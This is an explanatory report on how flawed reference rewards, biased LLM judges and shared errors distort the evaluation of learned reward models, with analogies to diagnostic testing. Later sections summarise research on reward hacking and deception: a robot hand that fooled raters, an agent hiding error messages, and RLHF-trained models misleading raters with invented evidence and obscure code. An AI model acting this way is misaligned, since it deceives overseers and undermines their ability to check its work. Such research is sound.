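A reference reward can be wrong because its rubric overlooks mistakes, its experts are hurried, or its judges are biased. The evaluator needs to know whether the better of two learned rewards will still score higher against it. That depends on how many errors the reference makes and, even more, on whether one of the learned rewards makes the same errors.

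### Adding the reference's error to a measured distance

Gleave and colleagues suggest a way to work with an imperfect reference when the true reward is expensive to consult. The creators of a benchmark query the true reward a limited number of times and fit a reference whose EPIC distance from it is at most ε. They pay this cost once, and everybody else compares learned rewards with the cheap reference. EPIC satisfies the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route), so

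D(learned, true) ≤ D(learned, reference) + ε

By the same rule, the true distance is at least the measured distance minus ε.

Suppose the reference is at most ε = 0.10 from the true reward, and two learned rewards, A and B, are 0.20 and 0.35 from the reference. A is then between 0.10 and 0.30 from the true reward, and B is between 0.25 and 0.45. These ranges overlap, so B may be the better reward even though it looks worse. The order is certain only if the measured distances differ by more than 2ε, or 0.20 here.

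An ε of 0.10 is hard to achieve because, by the formula for the EPIC distance, it requires a correlation of 0.98 with the true reward. If experts make independent errors and the scores of any two experts correlate at 0.6, reaching 0.98 requires averaging the scores of about 16 experts. A reference with a correlation of 0.90 has an ε of 0.22 and guarantees the order of two learned reward models only when their measured distances differ by more than 0.45.

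An imperfect reference can still identify bad rewards. In PointMaze, the preference reward was 0.069 from the true reward and the state-only AIRL reward was 0.572 from it. If an evaluator had measured those same distances from a reference instead, a correlation of 0.88 between the reference and the true reward would have been enough to prove that the preference reward was closer to the true reward. But the regression reward was 0.036 from the true reward, and proving that it was closer than the preference reward would have required a correlation above 0.999.

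Errors in the reference weaken the regret bound further. In the earlier grid example, where regret can't exceed 100, an ε of 0.10 gives a bound of 21,600 even when the learned reward matches the reference exactly. The value of ε also applies only to the coverage distribution on which it was measured.

These ranges describe the worst case. If the errors of the reference and the learned reward are unrelated, the correlation between the two is the product of their correlations with the true reward. The true distances of A and B are then about 0.17 and 0.34, so A is better. B can be better only if the reference and A depart from the true reward in the same direction, which an evaluator who knows only ε can't rule out.

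### Independent errors shrink the gaps

The effect of reference errors is easier to see with pairwise labels. Let *a* be the share of comparisons that the learned reward ranks correctly, and *r* the share that the reference ranks correctly. Like two annotators, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their errors are independent,

measured agreement = a·r + (1 − a)(1 − r)

*Beyond accuracy* (2020), which compares the mistakes of people and image classifiers, uses this amount as the agreement expected by chance between two observers of given accuracy. Chance agreement can be high. In an example from *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), two independent observers who are each right 95% of the time agree 90.5% of the time.

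With a reference that is right in 80% of comparisons, the formula gives these scores:

| True accuracy of the learned reward | Measured agreement |
|---|---|
| 100% | 80% |
| 90% | 74% |
| 70% | 62% |
| 50% | 50% |

If the reference is right 80% of the time, a perfect reward model scores only 80%, because it is marked wrong whenever the reference is wrong. The models are still ranked correctly, but the 20-point gap between the second and third shrinks to 12 points. In general, errors in the reference multiply every gap by 2*r* − 1, where *r* is the reference's accuracy, so the ranking stays correct as long as *r* is above 0.5.

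In the earlier example, detecting a true gap of 5 points took about 620 comparisons. With the 80% reference, the measured gap shrinks to 3 points, and detecting it takes about 1,730 comparisons. The extra comparisons are a minor problem if the reference is a model that can easily label thousands of them.

When a reference accepts or rejects single answers, the multiplier is the share of good answers it accepts minus the share of bad answers it accepts, as in Collot and colleagues' formula. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, warn that a judge can be accurate overall and still have a small multiplier. The earlier judge that called everything harmless has a multiplier of 0, because it accepts every answer, good or bad.

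Researchers sometimes defend a ranking by assuming that errors in the reference are independent of the methods being ranked. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) compares ways of finding wrong labels and assumes that people then correct every label found. It concedes that people make mistakes when relabelling but argues that the ranking holds if those mistakes are independent of the detection method. The argument is sound, but the independence assumption needs testing.

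There is evidence that disagreement among human labellers can leave rankings unchanged. In *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, Soboroff (2024) describes a 1998 study by Ellen Voorhees of the labels used to evaluate search engines. People disagreed about which documents were relevant, but swapping one person's labels for another's did not change how the search engines ranked.

Errors can coincide because some cases are hard for both the learned rewards and the reference. Suppose half the comparisons are easy, and two learned rewards, A and B, and the reference all get them right. On the hard half, A is right 80% of the time, while B and the reference are each right 60% of the time. Overall, A is 90% accurate, and B and the reference are each 80% accurate. Even if their errors on the hard half are independent, A agrees with the reference on 78% of all comparisons and B on 76%. The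 true gap of 10 points appears as 2, but the formula with *r* = 0.80 predicts 6.

The formula fails here because it uses the reference's average accuracy over all comparisons, while the measured gap depends only on those where the two learned rewards disagree. When they choose the same answer, they get the same credit whatever the reference chooses. In this example, the two learned rewards disagree only on hard comparisons.

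### Shared errors can reverse the order

Let *m* be the error rate of the learned reward, *e* the error rate of the reference, and *s* the share of comparisons that both get wrong. Then, with no assumption of independence,

measured agreement = 1 − m − e + 2s

Each error that a learned reward shares with the reference adds two agreements to its score. If each makes one mistake and the mistakes fall on different comparisons, the two disagree on both comparisons. If the mistakes fall on the same comparison, they agree on both, because both are wrong on one and right on the other. For example, suppose the reference gets 20 of 100 comparisons wrong. Learned reward A makes errors independently of the reference, while learned reward B repeats all 20 of the reference's errors and adds ten of its own.

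| Learned reward | Own errors | Errors shared with the reference | True accuracy | Measured agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 90% | 74% |
| B | 30 | 20 | 70% | 90% |

B beats A by 16 points although it is 20 points less accurate.

Suppose B's developers try to improve it. If they fix the 20 shared errors, B becomes as accurate as A, but its score drops from 90% to 70%. If they fix the other ten errors instead, B's accuracy rises only to 80%, but its score reaches 100% because B now matches the reference exactly. Developers who choose reward models by this score will favour a model that copies the reference, including its mistakes, over one that is more accurate than the reference.

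B is an extreme case, but even a few errors shared with the reference can reverse the order of two similarly accurate models. The less accurate model scores higher when its shared errors exceed the other model's by more than half the true gap in accuracy. That means more than ten extra shared errors per 100 comparisons for models 20 points apart, but anything more than one is enough for models 2 points apart.

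Even a very accurate reference can rank two learned rewards in the wrong order. Suppose the two rewards disagree on six of 100 comparisons, and the better one is right on four of those six. If the reference is 97% accurate and its three errors all fall on those four comparisons, the worse reward scores 4 points higher.

A model scores above its true accuracy if it repeats more than half of the reference's mistakes. In *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, Foody (2023) simulated a classifier no better than a coin toss and a 70% accurate reference, with errors correlated between the two. The classifier got a relatively high score on a measure that should be 0 for coin tossing. By the formula above, a reward model with 50% accuracy that repeats all the errors of a 70% accurate reference would agree with that reference 80% of the time.

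Soboroff found a similar effect in 2001. He picked documents at random from the pool that competing search engines had returned and treated them as the relevant ones. The best engines then looked like the worst. A later analysis showed that, under the random labels, an engine scored well by returning what other engines returned, whereas the best engines stood out by finding relevant documents that the others missed. Soboroff concludes that scoring against an answer key produced by a system measures similarity to that system, and that no system can score higher than the key.

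### Shared errors among language models

Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. Models from the same company had more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

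Kim and colleagues then used the best model from each company as a judge and treated its answers as the answer key. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. If the models' errors had been independent of the judge's, nearly all the scores would have been too low. A model gains undeserved credit when it gives the same wrong answer as the judge, and loses credit when it is right and the judge is wrong. The gains exceed the losses for weaker models, and the reverse is true for stronger ones. The judges also tended to overstate accuracy more for models from their own company, so errors in the key can change the models' ranking as well as compress their scores.

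Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that across nine judges and 39 models, judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The link remained after they controlled for accuracy, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. More accurate models also got higher scores, so the judges' scores reflected both accuracy and similarity. In one case, a judge appeared to rank two models in the wrong order. Qwen2.5-72B judged answers to difficult questions without seeing the solutions, and accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in its own family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen was right 41% of the time and Llama 51%. The reversal isn't certain, because the two formats differ.

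The choice of judge can change which model ranks first. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), five judges scored models on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions, and three different models took first place depending on the judge. Qwen tied for first when it judged itself but came last in the judges' combined ranking. On a second benchmark with more specific rubrics, four of the five judges gave identical rankings. Agreement among the judges therefore varies with the task, but neither result shows which ranking people would endorse.

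Agreement among several learned rewards has the same weakness. When no reference is available, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods or from different data and putting more trust in the largest cluster of similar ones. This is sensible if the methods fail in different ways, but comparison can't reveal an error that all the rewards share, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out for ensembles. A large cluster may consist of rewards that all favour long answers. Rewards built on the same base model can also cluster because they share a bias, since Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour answers from their own base model.

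*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) directly measured how much credit image classifiers get for sharing errors with the reference labels. It rescored 103 models on ImageNet-Hard, a set of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. When the benchmark accepted corrected labels as well as the original ones, the best model's score rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. About half of its apparent errors had been on images with no correct label. On part of the set, stricter scoring also removed credit for matching a wrong label, and the same model's score rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%. It gained about 9 points from answers wrongly marked as errors, but lost about 8 points that it had earned by naming something absent from the picture. Correcting many wrong labels can therefore leave a score almost unchanged.

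The ranking changed less than the scores. Kendall's tau between the original and corrected rankings was 0.90, so about one pair of models in 20 swapped order. Under the stricter scoring, models in the top ten moved by up to two places. This is reassuring for somebody who wants to separate good models from bad ones, but less so for somebody choosing among the best. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a study of search evaluation, notes that a high rank correlation is easy to get with many systems of varied quality, even if the judge can't separate the best of them.

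### What happens in diagnostic testing

Medical researchers have dealt with this problem for decades, because they often have to evaluate a new test against an older, unreliable one. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Storey, Huang and colleagues, 2015) illustrates it with typhoid fever. The usual reference is blood culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow the bacteria from a blood sample. Blood culture almost never gives a false positive but misses about half of all infections.

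Storey and colleagues constructed an example in which 20% of patients have typhoid. Their hypothetical new test has a true sensitivity of 80% (it detects 80% of infections) and a true specificity of 90% (it clears 90% of uninfected patients). They calculated how accurate the new test would appear against blood culture and against a second test with 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity.

| Reference | Correlation with the new test | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
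|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | – | 80% | 90% |
| Blood culture | 0 | 80% | 82% |
| Blood culture | 0.4 | 96% | 84% |
| Second test | 0 | 51% | 87% |
| Second test | 0.4 | 67% | 94% |
| Second test | 0.7 | 79% | 98% |

The correlations are among patients with the same true status. For blood culture, they apply only to infected patients, since culture gives no false alarms in this example.

An example with 1,000 patients, 200 of them infected, shows how the jump from 80% to 96% happens. Culture finds 100 of the infections and the new test finds 160. If the two tests are independent, the new test finds 80 of the 100 infections that culture found and 80 of the 100 that it missed. With a correlation of 0.4, it finds 96 of the first group and 64 of the second. The new test still finds 160 infections in total, but its sensitivity is now measured mostly on infections that are easy for both tests to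 detect.

The second test is more balanced than blood culture, yet it makes the new test look far worse. It flags 290 patients, of whom 120 are healthy. The new test correctly gives most of those 120 a negative result, but each of these negatives is counted as a missed infection. When the correlation rises to 0.7, the apparent sensitivity is almost right, but only because two errors nearly cancel. The apparent specificity is 8 points too high.

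The reference's false positives matter even more when real positives are rare, as dangerous chatbot answers usually are. For example, a classifier might catch 80% of dangerous answers and clear 80% of safe ones. If 10% of the answers are dangerous and the reference mislabels 10% of each kind, independently of the classifier's errors, the classifier's sensitivity appears to be 50% rather than 80% under Foody's equations, because half of the answers that the reference labels dangerous are safe.

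Storey and colleagues had to assume values for the correlations because nobody knows the real ones. In 16 published comparisons of blood culture with PCR tests, which detect the bacteria's DNA, the combined sensitivity of PCR was also 96%. Both methods can miss patients with few bacteria in their blood, so these comparisons can't show whether PCR is really that sensitive.

A test can also score worse because it is better than the reference. Doctors diagnose kidney injury from the level of creatinine in the blood, which can stay normal while the kidneys are failing. *Biomarkers for early diagnosis of AKI in the ICU* explains that if a newer marker detects the injury, the result may count as a false positive. *Perioperative acute kidney injury* adds that researchers began looking for new markers because creatinine was a poor one. Similarly, evaluators who test a new reward model against an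 older one may count its improvements as errors.

According to *Evaluation of the accuracy of diagnostic scales for a syndrome* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016), a test generally looks worse than it is when it has only a slight tendency to misclassify the same patients as its reference does, and better than it is when that tendency is strong.

Choosing between two tests can be safer than measuring one, because some of the bias affects both. Menten and Lesaffre (2015), in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, simulated such comparisons and found that, in realistic settings, an imperfect reference caused fairly little bias in the difference between two tests' sensitivities or specificities. The bias was strong only when one test's errors were closely correlated with the reference's and the other's were not. This is the case for A and B above, and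 for two reward models when only one comes from the same family as the reference.

Menten and Lesaffre also found that odds ratios were biased even when the errors were uncorrelated. The same happens with pairwise labels. A 90% accurate model has 9 to 1 odds of ranking a pair correctly and a 70% accurate model has 2.3 to 1, so the true odds ratio is 3.9. Measured against the 80% accurate reference, the ratio falls to 1.7. Differences in accuracy are safer to report, though they shrink too.

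### Where the analogy with preference labels breaks down

Menten and Lesaffre's result on differences depends partly on the reference they simulated, which missed some infections but gave few false positives. With independent errors, such a reference measures sensitivity almost correctly, as blood culture does in the typhoid example. Preference labels have no equivalent to this rare type of error, because a wrong label always makes the worse answer the winner, and if the answers appear in random order, this can happen in either position. Independent errors therefore shrink the measured differences between reward models, even though they can leave the differences between medical tests almost unchanged.

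Preferences may also have no underlying fact for a label to match, whereas a patient either has typhoid or doesn't, whatever the tests show. Suppose 60% of patients prefer the warmer of two answers and 40% prefer the shorter one. An annotator who picks the shorter answer hasn't made a mistake, but the label counts as an error if the true reward is supposed to follow the majority. If the true reward is supposed to follow each patient's own preference, the same label may be correct, depending on the patient. The reference's accuracy *r* has no definite value until the evaluator decides whose preferences count.

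The study by Wang, Zhou and colleagues is closer to this situation. It concerns a syndrome in Chinese medicine that doctors identify by judgement, with no definitive laboratory test. Among 204 stroke patients, a questionnaire was negative for 69% of those whom a panel of experts had judged free of the syndrome. When a statistical model allowed for mistakes by the experts, the estimate of the questionnaire's specificity rose from 69% to 87.5%. The model also estimated that the questionnaire was more sensitive than the experts.

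These estimates assume that the experts and the questionnaire err independently, which is doubtful if both reflect the same medical training. The study also cites a warning that such estimates are meaningless unless researchers first define the condition clearly. For preference labels, writing such a definition is often the hardest part.

The biggest difference from diagnostic testing is that training on a reward model changes the answers, whereas a test doesn't change the patients. Suppose the learned reward and the reference both give their highest scores to a type of flattering answer that users dislike, and 1% of the policy's answers are of this type. On a random sample of answers, this shared error barely affects the measured agreement. But with best-of-16 sampling, the system returns a flattering answer to 15% of prompts, and with best-of-100, to 63%. The reference score rises along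 with the learned score, so the policy looks successful to the evaluator.

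## Where bias in reference labels comes from

Shared errors often come from a bias that pushes many labels in the same direction, such as a preference for flattery. An evaluator who knows how a bias got into the reference can often tell which learned rewards are likely to share it.

### Faults in the answer key

Many benchmarks grade answers against stored reference answers, which are often written by a program because experts' time is expensive. *ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026) has 400 questions about the hospital records of 43 patients, such as whether a patient still has a certain condition. A program that reads doctors' notes produced the reference answers, and a physician corrected only 54 of them. When Stinard, an emergency physician, later audited 120 questions, he found that 56% of their reference answers were defective. Two outside physicians who reviewed a set of 100 items put the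 share at 61% to 64%.

The faults were systematic because the program treated "history of heart failure" as meaning that the heart failure was over, whereas doctors use the phrase for a chronic condition. The tested model correctly answered 59% of the questions whose reference was wrong, and a grader that followed the reference would have marked those answers wrong. Stinard concludes that the faults probably make models look worse than they are. That applies to models that read the notes as a doctor would, but a learned reward trained on the same program's output would repeat the misreading and be marked correct.

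Having physicians judge the answers avoids this fault, but the result then depends on the physician. Stinard and the two outside physicians each rated 100 answers, 50 from a language model alone and 50 from the same model with a record-search system that Stinard had built. Stinard accepted 46 answers, the senior outside physician 39, and the other, a resident, 65. The search system raised the share of correct answers by 36 and 30 points in the two senior physicians' ratings, but by only 2 in the resident's. Chance could explain part of this difference, since the sample is too small to rule out a gain of about 20 points by the resident's standard.

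### The rule for settling disagreements

When annotators disagree, the evaluator can drop the case, take a vote or ask someone else to decide. *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) shows how much this choice can matter. Cecil and Freedman collected chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infections, and divided them into short sections. Medical professionals, students, AI researchers and GPT-5 labeled which sections contained factual errors. Where these labels conflicted, Cecil and Freedman asked medical experts to decide, and separately asked professional fact-checkers, who had to find published evidence.

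The table shows GPT-5's precision and recall as an error detector, measured against three versions of the reference. Precision is the share of the items GPT-5 flags that are labeled as errors in the reference, and recall is the share of the items labeled as errors in the reference that GPT-5 flags.

| Reference | Sections | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous first labels only | 1,339 | 2% | 83% |
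| With medical experts' decisions | 1,730 | 90% | 71% |
| With fact-checkers' decisions | 1,688 | 90% | 80% |

The unanimous labels in the first row contain only six errors, because people overlook a lot when they read a long and mostly correct answer. Against these labels, GPT-5 looks useless because almost everything it flags counts as a false alarm, yet its verdicts are the same in all three rows. Measured against the experts' decisions, a single annotator found about 21% of the errors. If two annotators each find 21% independently, both find an error about 4% of the time and both miss it about 62% of the time. The errors that both miss enter the reference as correct text. A majority vote among three such annotators would record only about 11% of the errors.

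The 90% figure is probably too favourable. GPT-5 helped choose the sections for review, and the adjudicators read its comments before their final verdict. Some saw an error only after reading a comment, which may have informed them or merely persuaded them. The adjudicators also counted some problems that the first annotators had not been asked to look for, such as bad citations. In new runs whose output the adjudicators had not seen, precision and recall both fell, although recall was still far higher than a single annotator's.

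The adjudicators did not always agree either. Pairs of medical experts who reviewed the same section agreed on the verdict 81% of the time, and pairs of fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time. Cecil and Freedman therefore advise against treating any single adjudicator's verdict as final.

The amount of text that people label at once also affects how many errors they miss. Annotators rated some answers with at least three sections as fully accurate overall, but most of those answers had an error in at least one section. If an evaluator collects one overall score per medical answer, as in the plan for 600 labels, the experts will probably miss some errors that they would have caught by rating each section separately.

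The problem also appears in MedExpert, an existing set of chatbot answers about pregnancy and mental health. Cecil and Freedman applied the same procedure to part of it, and medical experts confirmed an error in 78% of the sections that GPT-5 had flagged and the original annotators had passed. Some of these errors were arguably outside the intended scope of MedExpert's labels, but others could have caused harm, such as a claim about how much bleeding is normal after amniocentesis.

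### Examples in the judge's prompt

If the reference is a language-model judge, its prompt can introduce a bias that none of the human labels contain. Evaluators often include a few graded examples in the prompt to show the judge what they want. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, tested whether the balance of accepted and rejected examples affects the verdicts. Their judge, Llama-3.1-8B, compared answers to questions about videos with reference answers. They kept 200 answers fixed for each of two benchmarks and changed only the four examples in the prompt. This table gives the share of answers the judge accepted:

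| Accepted examples | NExT-QA | MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 of 4, first set | 55.5% | 61.5% |
| 2 of 4, second set | 55.0% | 66.0% |
| 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| People's verdicts | 56.5% | 63.5% |

Three accepted examples in the prompt made the judge far too lenient, but three rejected examples did not make it too strict. On the full test sets, measured accuracy with the accepted examples was higher than the average for the other three prompts by 26.8 points on NExT-QA and 15.6 on MSVD-QA. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tends to accept answers, so accepted examples strengthen this tendency while rejected ones only offset it. They did not measure the judge's internal scores, which would have tested this explanation.

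The evidence for the one-sided pattern is limited because it comes from one small judge and a single set of examples with three acceptances. That set also had a different mix of question types, but Ahmad and colleagues argue that this can't explain such a large jump, because accuracy differed by only about 9 points between question types. A more extreme set of rejected examples might still make the judge too strict.

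In practice, the lenient case is more likely, because people tend to illustrate a task with good answers. Balancing the examples is easy, and Ahmad and colleagues also recommend averaging the results over at least four sets of examples. But a judge can match people's acceptance rate and still get many answers wrong. With the first balanced set on NExT-QA, the judge accepted 40 answers that people had rejected and rejected 42 that people had accepted. Its acceptance rate was within one percentage point of theirs, but it was wrong on 41% of the answers.

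### Raters who cannot see enough

Raters can follow good rules carefully and still give biased labels if they can't see what matters. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to grasp an object. The raters saw flat images of a three-dimensional scene, and the hand learned to move between the camera and the object, which looked to them like grasping. A reference built from the same images would have given this behaviour a high reward, however many raters the evaluator hired.

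*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) compares the policy that maximizes the true return, J, with the policy that maximizes J_obs, the return that raters infer from what they see. If neither policy maximizes both returns, the paper proves that the second must show at least one of two faults relative to the first. In deceptive inflation, raters overestimate the second policy's results by more than the first's, and J_obs is higher, as when a software agent hides error messages. In overjustification, the second policy sacrifices true return to make its good work more visible, as when an agent spends so long documenting its successes that it finishes less work. The theorem concerns ideal training, so it doesn't show how large either effect is in practice.

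Raters' oversights can bias a reward more when the labels are comparisons than when they are scores. In an example from Casper and colleagues, answers of type A are always worth 1 point to the rater. Answers of type B are worth 10, but raters notice their value only 40% of the time and otherwise judge them to be worth 0. A therefore wins 60% of comparisons, and a reward fitted to those comparisons ranks A higher. If the raters gave scores instead, B would average 4 points and rank higher.

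A rater who has access to all the information but too little time to use it is in a similar position.

### The dispute over misled raters

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues claimed that standard training on human feedback teaches language models to exploit such limits. In one task, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and raters had ten minutes to test it. Both tasks had known solutions, so the researchers could check the raters' decisions.

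The study tried two learned rewards for the story questions, one fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments and one to Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. Training barely improved correctness in any setting, but raters approved more answers. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

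| Setting | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and used more convincing invented evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the raters wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained the models on correctness itself, the models improved at the tasks and their errors misled raters far less often.

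In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR 2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that this training was standard. They inspected the code and found that it cut the stories to a small fraction of their length before passing them to the model. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were given none of the story. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward could favour only arguments that sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the policy chose the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of the questions.

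They then repeated the Chatbot Arena setting with full stories for both the policy and the reward model, using a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original set-up.

Chandna and colleagues blame the missing text for all of the original effect, but their control experiment doesn't fully support this. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell while the learned reward rose. The missing text explains why the policy learned so little, but the older model or the lack of reasoning probably contributed to the fall in accuracy.

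The reanalysis also has gaps. It retrained a policy in only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code that was harder to check. This objection is weaker because most of the descriptions were complete.

Wen and colleagues' measurements of the raters are still valid. The raters could read the whole story, and they approved more wrong answers after the policy was trained than before. This is good evidence that a policy trained on a reward that cannot check facts can learn to write errors that hurried people miss, but weak evidence that a well-built training process would have the same effect, or one as large. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has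 already happened in products optimised for users' approval.

An evaluator who had checked the raters only on the first model's answers would have overestimated their accuracy, so the earlier advice to test a reference on trained policies' answers also applies to human raters.

### The same approval in training and testing

Casper and colleagues identify a related weakness in how reward models are usually tested. When no true reward is available, developers train a policy on the learned reward and ask people whether they like the results. But the learned reward was also fitted to human approval. If raters approve of confident wrong answers, the reward model learns to score them highly, the policy learns to write them, and the raters in the final test approve of them again. Because training and evaluation fail on the same cases, the reward model passes the test. Holding out some labels for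 testing doesn't help, because new raters with the same habit make the same mistakes in those labels.

In the programming task in Wen and colleagues' study, the raters' verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the crude reward based on two easy tests, but only 0.49 with whether the program was correct. A reference built from these raters would therefore have agreed more closely with the crude reward than with whether the program was correct. Because the correlation between two raters was 0.63, the crude reward would also have looked nearly as reliable as another rater.

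Human approval can still reveal mistakes that the reward model makes on its own. In the experiment by Dubois and colleagues, annotators liked the policies less once optimisation had gone too far, even though annotators from the same project supplied the training labels. Human approval misses only the mistakes that the raters make. To find those, the evaluator needs a source with different weaknesses, such as an answer key, hidden program tests, or experts who have more time and access to sources. For the story questions, the correct answers came from three to five people without a time limit.

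### Errors and differences in what people want

People sometimes disagree even with enough time and information, because they want different things. Casper and colleagues cite projects in which annotators agreed with each other or with researchers only 63% to 77% of the time. They object that standard methods treat all disagreement as noise, so the reward reflects only the majority's preference.

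Averaging can even produce a reference that ranks first an answer that is nobody's first choice. Suppose half the patients score a technical answer 5 and a plain one 1, the other half do the reverse, and everybody scores a mixed answer 3.5. The technical and plain answers both average 3, so the reference ranks the mixed answer first. That ranking is sensible for a leaflet that every patient will read, but it is wrong for every patient if a chatbot can adapt its answer to each of them.

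In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured how closely general-purpose reward models match individual preferences. Their benchmark has 2,830 questions from different users about the arts, lifestyle and society, each with a rubric based on what the user said they needed. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a preferred answer that followed the rubric and a rejected answer written to avoid it. Human annotators scored both from 1 to 5. On the personal rubric, the preferred answers averaged at least 4.8 and the rejected ones less than 1.5. Both did well on general quality, though the preferred answers were somewhat better. For helpfulness, the preferred answers averaged 4.9 to 5.0 and the rejected ones 4.3 to 4.6.

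The most accurate reward model, Gemini 3 Flash, chose the preferred answer in 72% to 76% of the pairs, depending on the subject. When it also received the user's profile and rubric, it was right in 98% to 99%, so the pairs are easy to judge with that information. In the main test, the models received no information about the user. The lower scores therefore mostly show how often an individual's preferences match those of people in general, although Ma and colleagues describe them as a failure to personalise. Adding the user's earlier questions to the prompt made general-purpose models less accurate. Accuracy recovered, and often exceeded the original level, when a separate model first turned those questions into a list of likely needs.

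Ma and colleagues also call the benchmark a faithful predictor of training results, but their data do not support this. Across six reward models, the rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the trained policies' scores was 0.26 for best-of-*n* and 0.37 for PPO. With six models, a correlation below about 0.89 could easily be due to chance. The least accurate model produced the second-best policy with both methods. The annotators also judged the answers on the users' behalf, so the users never confirmed which answer they preferred.

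An evaluator can often separate errors from differences in values by showing the disagreeing raters the same evidence and asking them to explain their choices. If one rater overlooked a wrong dose, the two will probably agree once both have seen it. If one wants reassurance and the other wants brevity, more evidence won't resolve the disagreement, and a separate reference for each group of raters makes more sense than a vote. Separate references require more labels, because splitting the reserve of 130 medical answers between two equal groups leaves 65 for each, and a measured accuracy of 75% would then have a margin of error of more than 10 percentage points either way.

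## Correcting a flawed reference with a few trusted labels

An evaluator can still use a biased reference. A few hundred trusted expert labels can correct averages calculated from it, such as a learned reward's ranking accuracy, but not its results for individual cases. One method estimates the true accuracy from the measured accuracy and the reference's error rates. Another measures the average gap between the reference and the expert labels on a sample, then subtracts that gap from the average calculated with the reference.

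### Working back from the error rates

The agreement formula for independent errors predicts how often a learned reward of accuracy *a* agrees with a reference of accuracy *r*. Solving it for *a* gives

a = (measured agreement + r − 1) / (2r − 1)

With *r* = 0.80 and a measured agreement of 0.74, the corrected agreement is 0.54 / 0.60, or 0.90. The correction reverses the drop in agreement that the reference's errors caused.

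A reference that accepts or rejects single answers can make its two kinds of mistake at different rates. The formula then becomes

share of good answers = (share accepted + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge accepts 90% of good answers (its sensitivity), rejects 70% of bad ones (its specificity) and accepts 60% of a chatbot's answers, then half of the chatbot's answers are good. Statisticians call this calculation the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

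### When the inversion fails

Dividing by a small number magnifies errors in the measured agreement. A 1-point error becomes 1.7 points in the result at *r* = 0.80 and 10 points at *r* = 0.55. The evaluator also has to estimate *r*, and with 200 expert labels, the standard error of an 80% accuracy is 2.8 points. The same measured agreement would give a result of 94% if *r* were 0.77 and 86% if it were 0.83.

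Shared errors are worse because more labels don't remove the problem. Learned reward B from the earlier example was 70% accurate but agreed with the reference 90% of the time, since it repeated all of the reference's mistakes. The inversion gives B an accuracy of 117%, which is impossible, so the evaluator can at least tell that an assumption is wrong. If B had shared only half of the reference's mistakes, the inversion would have given 83%, which is no more usable but looks plausible.

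Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021) tested this kind of correction in simulations of medical tests in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*. Correcting for the reference's known error rates recovered a new test's accuracy when the two tests erred independently, even if the new test was better than the reference. The correction failed when their errors were correlated. It could also give accuracy estimates below 0% or above 100% when fewer than 10% or more than 90% of patients had the disease. The same problem could arise when evaluating chatbots, because dangerous answers often make up less than 10% of the total.

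One clinical example concerns a cell test for precancerous changes in 261 patients with HIV. The reference was a biopsy, which had a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 91% according to another study. Correcting for the biopsy's errors raised the cell test's estimated sensitivity from 65% to 89%. But if the biopsy's specificity had been 88%, the same correction would have given 106%. The published 95% interval for the corrected sensitivity, 79% to 95%, does not account for uncertainty in the biopsy's error rates.

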